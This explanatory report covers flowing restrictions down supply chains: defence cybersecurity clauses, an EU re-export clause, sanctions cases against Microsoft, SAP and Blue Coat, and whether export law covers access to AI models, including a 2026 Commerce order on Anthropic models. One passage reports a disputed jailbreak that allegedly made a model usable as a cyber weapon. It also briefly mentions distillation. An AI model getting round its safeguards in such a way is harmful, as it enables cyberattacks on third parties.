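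Outside assessment would have made that proof more reliable, and the Department planned to require it widely from 10 November 2026. It suspended the plan on 13 July in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (Department of War, 2026). *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* (Stone, 2026) reports that industry executives had warned that the requirement was driving small suppliers out of military work. The Small Business Administration supported the suspension. According to its figures, cited in SmallGovCon's *Department of War Suspends Introduction of Phase Two of CMMC*, compliance could cost a company up to $600,000, and about 100 approved assessors would have had to serve more than 120,000 small businesses.

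At those numbers, each assessor would have had about 1,200 clients. A Level 2 assessment is valid for three years, so each assessor would have had to complete about 400 a year, more than one a day. Even if the agency's count included many businesses that could have assessed themselves, there were not yet enough assessors to do the checks the Department required.

Contracting officers must now remove the outside-assessment requirements from contracts. Over half of the more than 1,100 responses to the Department's request for comments supported the pause, though companies that found the scheme expensive had the most reason to respond. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the Department's task force had outlined several short- and medium-term reforms by late October.

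Byte Back (2026) stresses that clause 7012 is still fully in force and self-assessments are still mandatory, and government assessors can still visit. But the Department is again relying on most suppliers to score themselves. Kovacs (2026), in *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*, describes two surveys in which contractors' confidence in their compliance exceeded their ability to prove it. The firms behind the surveys, Kiteworks and CyberSheath, sell compliance services, so they had an interest in that result.

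### Enforcement against a machine shop

The False Claims Act lets the government pursue lower-tier subcontractors with which it has no contract. The government can recover up to three times its losses, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money or *causes* somebody else to make one. Covington's *DOJ's Cyberfraud Initiative Targets the Esoteric and Evolving World* (2022) describes an initiative the Justice Department began in October 2021 to use the Act against contractors that break cybersecurity rules.

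Swiss Automation, an Illinois company that machines metal parts, sold parts to defence contractors, which billed the government. The government alleged that the company had knowingly failed to protect the drawings of those parts as clause 7012 required. On that theory, the contractors' bills were false because the work did not meet the security conditions, and Swiss Automation had caused the contractors to submit them. The Department of Justice's *Illinois Precision Machining Company Agrees to Pay $421,234* announced the settlement in December 2025.

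The Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* lists nine purchase orders dated between March 2022 and October 2023. The company paid $421,234, nearly three times the $146,231 included as restitution. It did not admit liability, and no court ruled on the government's theory.

In this case, liability reached the tier where the alleged breach occurred, and the machine shop paid even though its contracts were with other companies. The flow-down clause still mattered because the government had to show what security the shop was supposed to provide, and it alleged that the shop knew the rules applied to suppliers. A purchase order containing the clause is good evidence of both.

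The case is less encouraging about detection. It began when Jaime Gomez, a former quality-control manager at the company, sued on the government's behalf in August 2022 under the Act's whistleblower provisions. He received $65,291, or 15.5 percent of the settlement. The last purchase order came 14 months after he sued, and the settlement took more than three years. Swiss Automation also sold directly to prime contractors, so the case doesn't show that the government can do the same to a supplier three tiers down. The Act's wording would allow it, but somebody would have to discover the breach and connect it to a particular claim for payment.

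Such settlements are also rare. Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Settles Cybersecurity FCA Claims with PE Firm and Government Contractors* counts the two announced on 31 July 2025 as the fifth and sixth of the year. In one, the private equity firm Gallant Capital Partners settled alongside the contractor Aero Turbine, so investors may also have reason to ask about security.

Exporters can't easily use this remedy, because the Act protects federal money. A foreign dealer who resells an American rifle in breach of a promise makes no claim for payment from the US government, and neither does a company that resells access to an AI model to private customers.

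### The European clause against re-export to Russia

The European Union has tried to use contracts to pass a restriction from the seller towards the final buyer. Since 20 March 2024, Article 12g of its main trade sanctions regulation on Russia has required exporters of certain goods to include a contract term that bars their buyers from re-exporting the goods to Russia or for use in Russia. The rule covers firearms, aviation goods and the battlefield electronics that the EU and its allies call common high priority items. Sales to partner countries such as the United States and Japan are exempt.

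The regulation requires the contract to contain "adequate remedies" for a breach, and the exporter must tell its national authority when it learns of one. The European Commission has published a model clause that lets the exporter end the contract and claim a penalty. The parties set the penalty as a percentage of the contract's value or the price of the goods.

The model clause also covers resellers, though less strictly than the American clauses do. The buyer promises its "best efforts" to stop companies further down the chain from defeating the ban, and agrees to maintain a system for detecting those that do. Article 12g itself does not require the buyer to put the ban in its own sales contracts. A Turkish distributor might therefore have accepted the clause even though its customer in Kyrgyzstan had made no such promise.

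| | US defence cybersecurity clauses | EU clause on re-export to Russia |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Must the first company pass the clause on? | Yes, if the next company will handle covered information | No, though the model clause requires best efforts to control resellers |
| Who checks the next company? | The company that hires it, and sometimes the government | The buyer, under the model clause |
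| Can the government inspect lower tiers? | Yes, if each contract contains the assessment clause | The clause gives it no such right |
| Who can punish a breach? | The customer, and the government under the False Claims Act | The exporter, against its own buyer |

The exporter is reluctant to enforce the contract because ending it means losing a customer. It also may not want to look hard for a breach that it would then have to report. The penalty may not deter the buyer either. Suppose a distributor can make an extra €50,000 by sending a €100,000 consignment to Russia. If the contract sets a penalty of half the price and the exporter has a one in ten chance of discovering the sale, the expected penalty is only €5,000. As with end-use certificates, the threat of losing future supplies would deter only a buyer that needs them.

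There appears to be no published estimate from 2025 or 2026 of how much the clause itself has changed trade through third countries. A fall in exports to Kyrgyzstan, for example, could have another cause. In December 2023, the month the EU adopted the clause, the United States threatened sanctions against foreign banks that financed Russia's military suppliers, and banks became more cautious about payments. Customs records also don't show which sales contracts contain the clause. Researchers could compare trade in covered goods with trade in similar uncovered ones before and after March 2024. They could also use the exemption for contracts signed before 19 December 2023, which lasted until 20 December 2024 at the latest. Even a clear fall might only mean that traders had rerouted goods through a different country.

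### When a clause binds beyond the second tier

A clause legally binds the plating firm only if every contract in the chain from the prime contractor down to the firm contains it. Companies that follow the rules are likely to pass the clause on if it requires them to copy it into their subcontracts. This requirement won't stop a company from leaving the clause out on purpose, so the party at the top of the chain needs to see a sample of the lower contracts, or at least a list of the companies that signed them.

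The party at the top of the chain also needs rights against the plating firm. Otherwise it depends on the machine shop to enforce the clause, and the shop may have broken the same rules or may not want to lose a cheap supplier. An exporter could follow Crowley's example and have each reseller's contract name the exporter as entitled to enforce the terms. If the last buyer is abroad, the exporter also needs a court or arbitrator whose decision can be enforced against that buyer.

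These rights are of little use unless news of a breach can reach the top of the chain without passing through the company responsible. In defence purchasing, a breach can come to light through a direct incident report, a government assessor or an employee who can receive a share of the settlement. The EU clause has no equivalent of the assessor or the employee's share, and it relies on the buyer to monitor its own customers.

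Finally, the last company must have something to lose. A machine shop that wants more defence work has, because government money ultimately funds its orders. A trader who has already received and paid for a crate of microchips may need nothing more from the manufacturer. A customer with hosted access to an AI model has more to lose than that trader, because it needs somebody else's servers for every request.

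## Passing conditions down a chain of software resellers

Software makers have an advantage over rifle manufacturers and defence contractors because they can require the final customer to accept a contract with them before the program will run. A licence shown during installation comes directly from the maker, so unlike a flow-down clause, it doesn't depend on resellers to pass it on.

Suppose a Californian company sells design software to an engineering firm in Turkey through a distributor in Dubai and a reseller in Istanbul. The software maker would normally rely on three contracts. The first is a distributor agreement, in which the Dubai company accepts the maker's conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Computerlinks FZCO* (2013) describes such an agreement between Blue Coat, a Californian maker of web-filtering equipment, and its Dubai distributor, which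 had to obey US export rules and name the end user in every order. The second is a reseller agreement, which puts similar duties on the Istanbul company. The third is the end-user licence, which the engineering firm accepts when it installs the software.

An end-user licence can be as strict as an arms certificate. *Vernor v. Autodesk, Inc.* (2010), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, sets out the licence terms for one version of AutoCAD, a design program. Customers could not transfer the software without the consent of its maker, Autodesk, or use it outside the Western Hemisphere. They also had to enter an activation code within a month of installing it. Before issuing the code, Autodesk confirmed that the serial number was genuine, that no other customer had registered it, and that the customer hadn't already replaced the copy with an upgrade. But the customer could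 then use the code to activate the software on more computers without telling Autodesk.

### When a copy changes hands

The end-user licence binds only those who accept it. If a reseller's technician installs the program and clicks "accept", the customer may later argue that it never agreed to the terms. A trader who buys a copy to resell may never install it, and so may never accept the licence.

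Timothy Vernor was such a trader. In 2007 he bought four used copies of AutoCAD, with the activation codes handwritten on the box, from a firm called CTA. CTA had upgraded to a newer version for $495 a copy instead of the full price of $3,750, and was supposed to destroy the old copies in return for the discount. Vernor listed his copies on eBay. Autodesk complained about each listing and eBay removed it, then restored it after Vernor objected and Autodesk didn't reply.

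Vernor had never accepted the licence, so Autodesk relied on copyright instead of contract. Under the first sale doctrine in US law, the owner of a copy may resell it without the copyright holder's permission. The court held that a software user is a licensee, not an owner, and so can't use this doctrine, if the maker specifies that it is granting a licence, significantly restricts transfers and imposes notable restrictions on use. Autodesk had done all three, so CTA didn't own the copies, and both its sale and Vernor's infringed Autodesk's copyright. If CTA had owned them, its sale would still have broken its contract with Autodesk, but Autodesk would have had no copyright claim against Vernor. The court sent the case back to the lower court to decide whether Autodesk had misused its copyright.

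Two years later, the European Union's highest court reached nearly the opposite result in *UsedSoft v Oracle* (2012). UsedSoft, a German company, traded in used licences for Oracle's database software, which most customers downloaded from Oracle's website. Oracle's contract described the right to use the software as non-transferable. The court nevertheless classified the transaction as a sale, because the customer paid a fee for a copy it could use for an unlimited time. Oracle could then no longer oppose the resale of that copy, regardless of the contract's terms. The court reasoned that software makers could otherwise escape the rule by calling every sale a licence.

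The European ruling leaves makers some control. A customer that resells its software must make its own copy unusable, and the maker may use product keys or other technical means to ensure this. A customer with a licence for more users than it needs can't split the licence and sell the surplus. The ruling doesn't cover separate service contracts, such as those for maintenance. A maker that wants to control retransfer in Europe has good reason to offer a subscription or hosted access, because the customer then has no permanent copy to resell.

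Both cases were about copyright. A trader who can lawfully resell a used licence in Germany could still break sanctions by selling it to a prohibited buyer.

### What the law expects a seller to know

BIS enforces American export rules for dual-use items, including software. The U.S. Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) enforces sanctions, which forbid most dealings with certain countries and with the people and companies on its lists.

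Under the export rules, a seller can "know" something without being sure of it. The definition quoted by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2004) says that knowledge of a circumstance includes "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Officials may infer this awareness if a seller consciously disregarded facts it knew or wilfully avoided learning them. The definition also covers related phrases such as "reason to know", according to the blog NYU Compliance & Enforcement. A seller that sees a distributor advertise an office in Tehran and decides not to ask about it may therefore count as knowing that its goods will go to Iran.

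US sanctions on Iran forbid exports to a third country if the seller knows or has reason to know that the goods are intended specifically for Iran. A federal appeals court applied this test in *Epsilon Electronics, Inc. v. TREA, et al*. Epsilon, a Californian wholesaler of car stereos and accessories, sent 39 shipments worth about $3.4 million to a distributor in Dubai between 2008 and 2012. According to Justia's *Epsilon Electronics v. US Department of Treasury* (2017), OFAC had to show that Epsilon had reason to know the distributor meant to send the goods to Iran, but not that they arrived there.

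Baker McKenzie's *DC Circuit Decides Appeal of OFAC Civil Penalty in Iran Sanctions Case* explains that circumstantial evidence, such as photos and contact details on a distributor's public website, can be enough for OFAC to find a violation. The court accepted OFAC's findings on 34 shipments but rejected those on the last five, because OFAC had not properly considered emails between the seller, Epsilon, and one of the distributor's managers that might have supported Epsilon's defence. Information from a distributor can therefore help a seller defend itself.

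A seller of ordinary goods that sees no warning signs faces little risk under this standard. Zawya (2013), in a report on Blue Coat, said that a company that has legally sold its goods to an exporter isn't obliged to track where they end up. Software makers face more risk because they often keep dealing with the user after the sale. When a blocked company activates a program or downloads an update, the maker's own servers may be supplying that company. In the Microsoft case below, OFAC counted such activations as violations although it had no evidence that Microsoft's management or US offices knew of them at the time. It treated Microsoft's "reason to know" as an aggravating factor.

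### Three chains that failed

| | Microsoft | SAP | Blue Coat |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Chain | Microsoft's Irish subsidiary, reseller, blocked customer | SAP, partner, front company, user in Iran | Blue Coat, Dubai distributor, regional reseller, Syrian buyers, state telecoms company |
| Sales in the sanctions or export case | 2012 to 2019 | 2013 to 2018 | 2010 to 2011 |
| Value of those sales | $12.1 million | $3.7 million | $1.4 million |
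| Who paid, and how much | Microsoft, $3.3 million | SAP, over $8 million | The distributor, $2.8 million |
| How the sales came to light | Microsoft reported them | SAP reported them | Activists published evidence |

### Microsoft and its Russian resellers

Microsoft's Russian subsidiary helped find customers and negotiate bulk agreements with them, so some Microsoft employees dealt directly with the end users. But a reseller signed the supply contract and collected the money, and Microsoft's Irish subsidiary billed the reseller once a year. OFAC (2023) found 1,339 apparent violations of its sanctions, 1,252 of them under the rules on Russia and Ukraine and the rest involving Cuba, Iran and Syria. More than 100 blocked parties benefited.

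In some sales programmes, resellers didn't give Microsoft full or accurate details of the final customers, and Microsoft didn't get them elsewhere. But better information from resellers would not have solved the problem, because Microsoft often failed to use what it had. Its screening didn't combine names, addresses and tax numbers held in different databases. It missed names in Cyrillic or Chinese script, although many customers in Russia and China filled in their orders that way. It also missed unlisted companies whose majority owner was on the sanctions list. When OFAC added names to the list, Microsoft was sometimes slow to check its existing customers.

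Some Microsoft employees in Russia worked around the screening. After Microsoft rejected a subsidiary of Stroygazmontazh, a blocked oil and gas company, they arranged its orders under a pseudonym. A separate BIS export case covered seven occasions in 2016 and 2017 when employees of Microsoft's Russian subsidiary caused its Irish subsidiary to sell or enter into licences that would give restricted parties access to software, according to HSF Kramer's *BIS and OFAC reach sanctions settlement with Microsoft* (2023). The buyers included United Shipbuilding Corporation. Microsoft admitted the conduct in the BIS case, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Microsoft to Pay Over $3.3M in Total Combined Civil Penalties* (2023).

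Customers activated their software with product keys, and the process relied at least partly on servers in the United States. Microsoft therefore had a record of contact with users it had never sold to directly. It could have checked each key against its customer records at activation, although an activation doesn't reveal who owns the company using the key.

Microsoft found the violations before investigators did, through a review of past sales that it started itself. It examined thousands of transactions, researched who owned its customers, and had more than 20 Russian-speaking lawyers read correspondence. OFAC doesn't say that activation data led to the discovery. The review came late, since the violations began in 2012 and continued until April 2019.

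Microsoft paid OFAC about $2.98 million, less than 1 percent of the legal maximum of $404.6 million. OFAC gave it credit for reporting the sales and for the changes it made afterwards, including screening customers continuously rather than only at purchase. BIS set a penalty of $624,013 but reduced it by $276,382 because of the OFAC settlement.

### SAP and the missing address check

SAP, a German maker of business software, sold through partners in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, Germany and Malaysia. The partners sold to companies that SAP called "pass-through entities", which provided the software to users in Iran. OFAC (2021) counted 190 apparent violations, of which 13 were sales of software licences, 169 were sales of maintenance and updates, and eight were cloud subscriptions. SAP therefore had many chances after the first sale to ask who was using its product.

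SAP could also have checked where customers were downloading its software, because a device's Internet Protocol (IP) address usually indicates which country it is in. Internal audits in 2006, 2007, 2010 and 2014 found that SAP didn't check these addresses and so couldn't tell where the downloads were going. The 2006 audit recommended a tool to verify customers' locations, and the findings reached the executive board in 2010. SAP's American delivery provider could already do the check, but SAP didn't begin it until 2015, nine years after the first audit.

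SAP confirmed the problem once it looked at the addresses. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *SAP Admits to Thousands of Illegal Exports of its Software Products*, SAP and its partners released software, upgrades or patches to users in Iran more than 20,000 times between 2010 and 2017. OFAC's figure of 190 is far lower because it covers sales rather than separate releases, and over a shorter period. Most of the downloads went to 14 companies that SAP's partners knew were Iranian-controlled fronts. A check that flagged repeated downloads from Iran would probably have led SAP to these customers quickly.

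SAP had other warnings. Some partners advertised their Iranian business on their websites. Between 2011 and 2016, whistleblowers told the company that front companies in the Emirates, Turkey and Malaysia were buying its software, and SAP later found that this was true. Some SAP managers oversaw sales they knew were for Iranian companies, and in one case staff travelled to Iran to secure the business. These managers would have learned nothing new from an address check, but it could have blocked the downloads or alerted colleagues who weren't involved.

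The cloud sales are the closest precedent among these cases for hosted access to an AI model. Starting in 2011, SAP bought several American cloud companies. Its reviews before and after the purchases found that the companies had weak controls on exports, or none, and SAP let them keep operating largely as separate businesses. About 2,360 users in Iran reached the services through customers in other countries that had given them access. Checking only the customer that signed the contract would have missed these users, who had to connect to SAP's servers each time they used the service.

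SAP also used its address data before investigators did and reported the violations itself, but only after ignoring its auditors for years. Prosecutors agreed not to charge the company, which gave up $5.14 million in gains as part of the combined settlement. It also spent more than $27 million on improvements, including blocking connections from embargoed countries and having outside auditors review its partners' proposed sales.

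### Blue Coat's devices in Syria

Microsoft and SAP failed to make use of information they already had. Blue Coat had asked for the right information, and its distributor lied.

In August 2010, Rashid Albuni, the general manager of a Damascus company, asked a regional reseller for prices on Blue Coat devices that monitor and control web traffic. The reseller passed the order to Computerlinks FZCO, Blue Coat's authorised distributor in Dubai. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Aiman Ammar, Rashid Albuni, Engineering Construction & Contracting Co* traces four orders for such devices.

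| Date of order | Devices | End user named to Blue Coat |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| 29 October 2010 | 8 | Iraq's telecoms ministry |
| 31 December 2010 | 6 | Iraq's telecoms ministry |
| 15 May 2011 | 5 | Liwalnet, an Afghan internet provider |
| 5 June 2011 | 3 | Turkish Marine Services |

All the devices were for Syria, which was under an American embargo, and the main user was the state-run telecoms company. BIS charged Computerlinks over the first three orders. It concluded that the distributor knew the devices were going to Syria, because emails and shipping papers mentioned the country and a payment came from there. In April 2011 Computerlinks also provided technical support to help the Syrian user monitor individuals and stop them from evading censorship. A BIS officer had met its managing director in November 2009 to discuss export rules, so the company could not easily claim ignorance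 of them.

The distributor agreement gave Blue Coat a named end user for every order, but didn't ensure that the name was correct. For the Iraqi orders, the contact given for the ministry was Albuni, whose email address on the first order was a personal one. Blue Coat could have called the ministry to check, which would probably have exposed the lie. The digital rights group EFF (2013) argued that companies should identify the actual buyer however many middlemen there are, and thought Blue Coat would probably have discovered the scheme if it had done so.

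The devices also contacted Blue Coat's servers from Syria, but *Behind Blue Coat* (Dalek and Senft, 2011) reports that the company told The Wall Street Journal it didn't monitor where these messages came from. The French website Reflets.info and the activist group Telecomix began publishing evidence of the devices in August 2011. Blue Coat at first denied selling to Syria, then admitted on 29 October that 13 of its devices were there. *Blue Coat Products Enable Web Censorship in Syria* (Schneier, 2011) cites the newspaper's finding that the devices had service and support contracts, which Blue Coat cut off only then.

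Blue Coat's first count was also too low. It traced 13 of 14 devices, a number that matches the two Iraqi orders, but the BIS documents list eight more from May and June 2011. Telecomix claimed in May 2013 to have found 34 devices in Syria.

Computerlinks paid $2.8 million, which was twice the value of the goods in its case and the most the law allowed, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2013). It also had to hire outside auditors to review its exports three times. BIS did not charge Blue Coat in either order, and Blue Coat said that Computerlinks had deceived it.

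### Resellers outside the maker's country

An American maker can go to an American court to stop a trader such as Vernor, but it may struggle to enforce a contract against a reseller abroad. The US government has more influence over foreign resellers because it can cut them off from American goods. BIS told Computerlinks that it could lose its export privileges for a year if it didn't pay the penalty or complete the audits.

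BIS also fined Albuni, his associate Aiman Ammar and three of their companies a total of $7 million, but they had to pay only $250,000, in four instalments over about two years. BIS suspended the rest and agreed to waive it if they paid on time and committed no further violations. The order barred them from American exports, though they could try to buy under new names.

Other suppliers could have added to the pressure on Computerlinks by dropping it. Blue Coat told investors that it had cut ties with the distributor. But EFF found that 18 technology companies, including Blue Coat's subsidiary Crossbeam, were still using Computerlinks in the region after the penalty.

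### Cutting off a user after the sale

How fully a maker can cut off a forbidden user depends on the product. SAP deactivated thousands of cloud users in Iran, who then had no copy of the software to keep using. Microsoft cancelled licence keys so that blocked customers could no longer activate its programs, and changed its procedures so that it could disable access to its products and services when it discovered a sanctioned party. Blue Coat could stop updates and support, but it said it had no "kill switch" for devices already in Syria.

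Dalek and Senft's report includes the results of a test of whether those devices still exchanged information with Blue Coat in July 2012. Researchers created new websites offering ways around censorship, a type of site that Syria blocked. They submitted one group to Blue Coat, which classified the sites correctly within a day, but five days later people could still reach them through a Syrian connection. The researchers visited another group only through Syria, and Blue Coat had not classified those sites after two weeks. These results suggest that the devices were neither receiving updates nor sending data back, but they aren't conclusive because the Syrian connection may not have blocked such sites anyway.

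If the updates did stop, the Syrian censors still had working equipment, but it gradually became outdated. The security engineer Ross Anderson said in the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *US company admits its technology has been used by Syrian government* (2011) that most authoritarian governments couldn't keep their filters current without continuous support from Western suppliers. But a maker that cuts off updates also loses track of where a device is, because the device no longer contacts its servers.

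Address checks have limits even while the connection lasts. A user can route traffic through a server in another country, and someone on a business trip can look like a forbidden customer. SAP's 20,000 downloads show that many users don't hide their location when nobody is checking, but not how many would still be visible once they knew that SAP blocked Iranian addresses.

### Settlements and the failure rate

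These cases do not show how often software resale chains fail. Microsoft's $12.1 million is the value of the sales it found and reported, with no total for its sales through resellers to compare it against. The cases are also not a random sample, because two of the companies looked for violations and reported them, and activists exposed the third chain. A maker that never reviews its sales, and whose customers attract no attention, would not appear in the record.

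Internet scans by outside researchers can reveal some of what settlements miss. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found Blue Coat devices on public networks in 83 countries, including Iran, Syria and Sudan, all then under US sanctions. But a scan finds only devices that are visible from the internet, and it doesn't show who sold them or whether the sale was legal.

Software makers are better placed to measure the problem. As with random return requests for chips, they could draw a random sample of active licences and compare the actual users with the customers their resellers named. The three settlements include no such sample. They also cover sales that ended by April 2019, so they can't show how well Microsoft's continuous screening or SAP's address checks have worked since then.

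## Whether export law covers access to an AI model

Microsoft's licences, SAP's updates and Blue Coat's devices all reached people whom American law barred from receiving them. The law is less clear when a user abroad accesses an AI model through a reseller, because the model stays on its server. If export law doesn't cover that access, a developer that wants to control resale has to rely mainly on its contracts.

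### Weights, computing power and hosted access

American rules for dual-use exports could apply to three parts of the AI supply chain. Model weights may count as technology, the chips and servers that supply computing power are physical items, and hosted access is a service.

The US Export Administration Regulations control items, so they easily cover chips. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* describes a licence requirement for advanced chips dating from November 2023. The requirement applies to any buyer with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or certain other countries, wherever the buyer operates.

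Export law fits model weights fairly well too. The legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls them the "cleanest fit" among the parts of a model that the government might want to control. Sending a weights file abroad is an export. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country. A Chinese engineer on a temporary visa who opened a controlled weights file in San Francisco could therefore put the employer in breach. The rule doesn't apply to releases to citizens or lawful permanent residents.

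American export law fits hosted access badly because the user never receives the weights or the source code, so there is no item to follow from one dealer to the next, as there is with a rifle. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), BIS said in opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely through the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands.

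### The 2025 rule on model weights

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which explicitly controlled the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 calculations, unless the developer had published the weights. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) explains that the rule sorted countries into three groups for both chips and weights. The first group needed no licence, the second could expect approval, and the third, which included China, could expect refusal.

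The rule also gave cloud providers a reason to question their customers. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) warned that a provider might be aiding a violation if a foreign company rented its American servers, trained a model on them and sent the weights abroad. It advised providers to ask whether customers intended to export their models.

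On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. BIS stopped enforcing the rule, but by mid-2026 it had not removed the text from the Code of Federal Regulations. It planned to do so by the end of September 2026.

Without that rule, the United States enforces no control specific to model weights. The general rules still forbid supplying controlled technology to certain users, such as foreign military-intelligence bodies, and unpublished weights probably count as technology. Published weights are probably outside the regulations, which exempt widely available software. Apart from sanctions, only the developer's licence terms restrict someone who passes on a published model.

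### Renting chips instead of buying them

A Chinese company that can't buy advanced chips may be able to rent time on them in a data centre elsewhere. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. The providers would also have had to make their foreign resellers do the same, so this know-your-customer rule would have worked something like a flow-down clause. Commerce doesn't appear to have finalised the proposal.

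*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026) reports that the Cloud Security Act, a bill from June 2026, would let cloud providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. This suggests that providers still had no general duty to report it.

The U.S. Congress's *Remote Access Security Act* would go further by adding remote access to the activities that Commerce can control. The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* records that the House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 and that the Senate sent it to its banking committee. The bill was still pending at the end of June, and it will lapse in January 2027 if the Senate hasn't passed it by then.

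According to a BillTrack50 summary, the bill covers a foreign person who uses a controlled item remotely over a network, if this poses a serious risk to national security. Renting a chip clearly fits this description. Sending prompts to a model might also fit, since the model runs on controlled chips, but Commerce would have to settle this in its regulations.

Commerce can also restrict remote access through its conditions for exporting chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the terms on which the agency would consider some chip sales to China. Among other conditions, it required the recipient to screen its own customers and keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. The rule therefore covers the buyer's customers, but it relies on the buyer to check them.

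In September 2026, Avellar and Grunewald still described cloud access as something export rules might one day cover. On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to limit remote access from certain countries to advanced chips and servers, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026). *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026) describes the rule's target as China's remote access to advanced computing power. The rule therefore concerns renting the machines, which is different from using a model that someone else runs on them.

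### The order of 12 June 2026

Commerce had by then already tried to control access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Chow (2026) explains in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* that the two had similar technical foundations. The public could use Fable 5, which had extra safeguards, while Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to trusted partners.

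Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access either model. The requirement applied worldwide, including to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, adds that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone.

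The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, that made the model usable as a cyber weapon. The partner was reportedly Amazon. Sacks also said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said this had revealed only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

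### Whether a prompt can be an export

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which BIS uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for something. BIS had sent Nvidia such notices about chips for China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, written before the letter became public, correctly identified the type of notice and the statute most likely behind it, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It said such notices usually concern particular counterparties and called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

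Just Security described the notices as a way to stop exports that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, relied on two other powers. One lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The military-intelligence power doesn't obviously justify a ban that also covered civilians in Canada.

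Sharing technology or source code with a foreigner inside the United States is an export only if it counts as a "release." Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether answering a prompt is a release, because the Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2016 that potential access to technology isn't a release unless it reveals the technology.

Commerce could reply that answers do reveal something about a model, because a rival can send it huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of doing this, which is called distillation. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a release, the possibility of distillation probably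 doesn't make hosted access one either.

Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government. Some answers might themselves count as technology, for example if they contained information necessary to develop controlled tools for cyberattacks. A user plainly receives the answer, so the release requirement is met. But most answers contain no such information, and the letter restricted the models without mentioning particular outputs. To justify stopping every answer, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't stop the dangerous ones, which was the point in dispute.

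Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown also cite the Remote Access Security Act as a sign that Commerce lacked authority over remote access, since Congress would hardly need to grant a power that Commerce already had. This is some evidence, but legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about an existing power. Overall, the government had a reasonable case for controlling who could handle the weights, but a weak one for controlling ordinary users' access to the model.

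An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the order a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide.

### How Commerce eased and then lifted the order

Lutnick partly relaxed the order on 26 June. Anthropic could supply Mythos 5 without a licence to its own foreign employees and to organisations listed in an annex, including their foreign employees. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) puts the number of approved institutions at more than 100. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that Fable 5 remained restricted and that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

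This was much easier to comply with than the first letter, because Anthropic can check which organisation holds an account but had no reliable way to check the nationality of everyone who used it. The annex worked like an arms licence that names its end users. The exemption let an approved bank give access to its foreign staff, but not to a foreign supplier missing from the annex.

On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic said Fable 5 would return worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

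Commerce can therefore still influence who gets a model even when no licence requirement is in force. That June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. An executive order earlier in the month had set up a voluntary scheme for showing new models to the government before release. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) questions how voluntary the scheme is when export controls may follow. It was also unclear what developers had to do to avoid such controls. Hoefer's *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026) notes that no published standard linked the results of government model tests to particular restrictions.

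### What the order meant for clouds and foreign staff

If the contract-review tool described earlier had run on Fable 5 through Anthropic's own platform, its requests would have started to fail on the evening of 12 June. 9to5Mac quotes Anthropic instructing customers to switch their integrations to other Claude models. The integrator could have done that quickly, and the law firm might have noticed only that the tool had become slightly worse.

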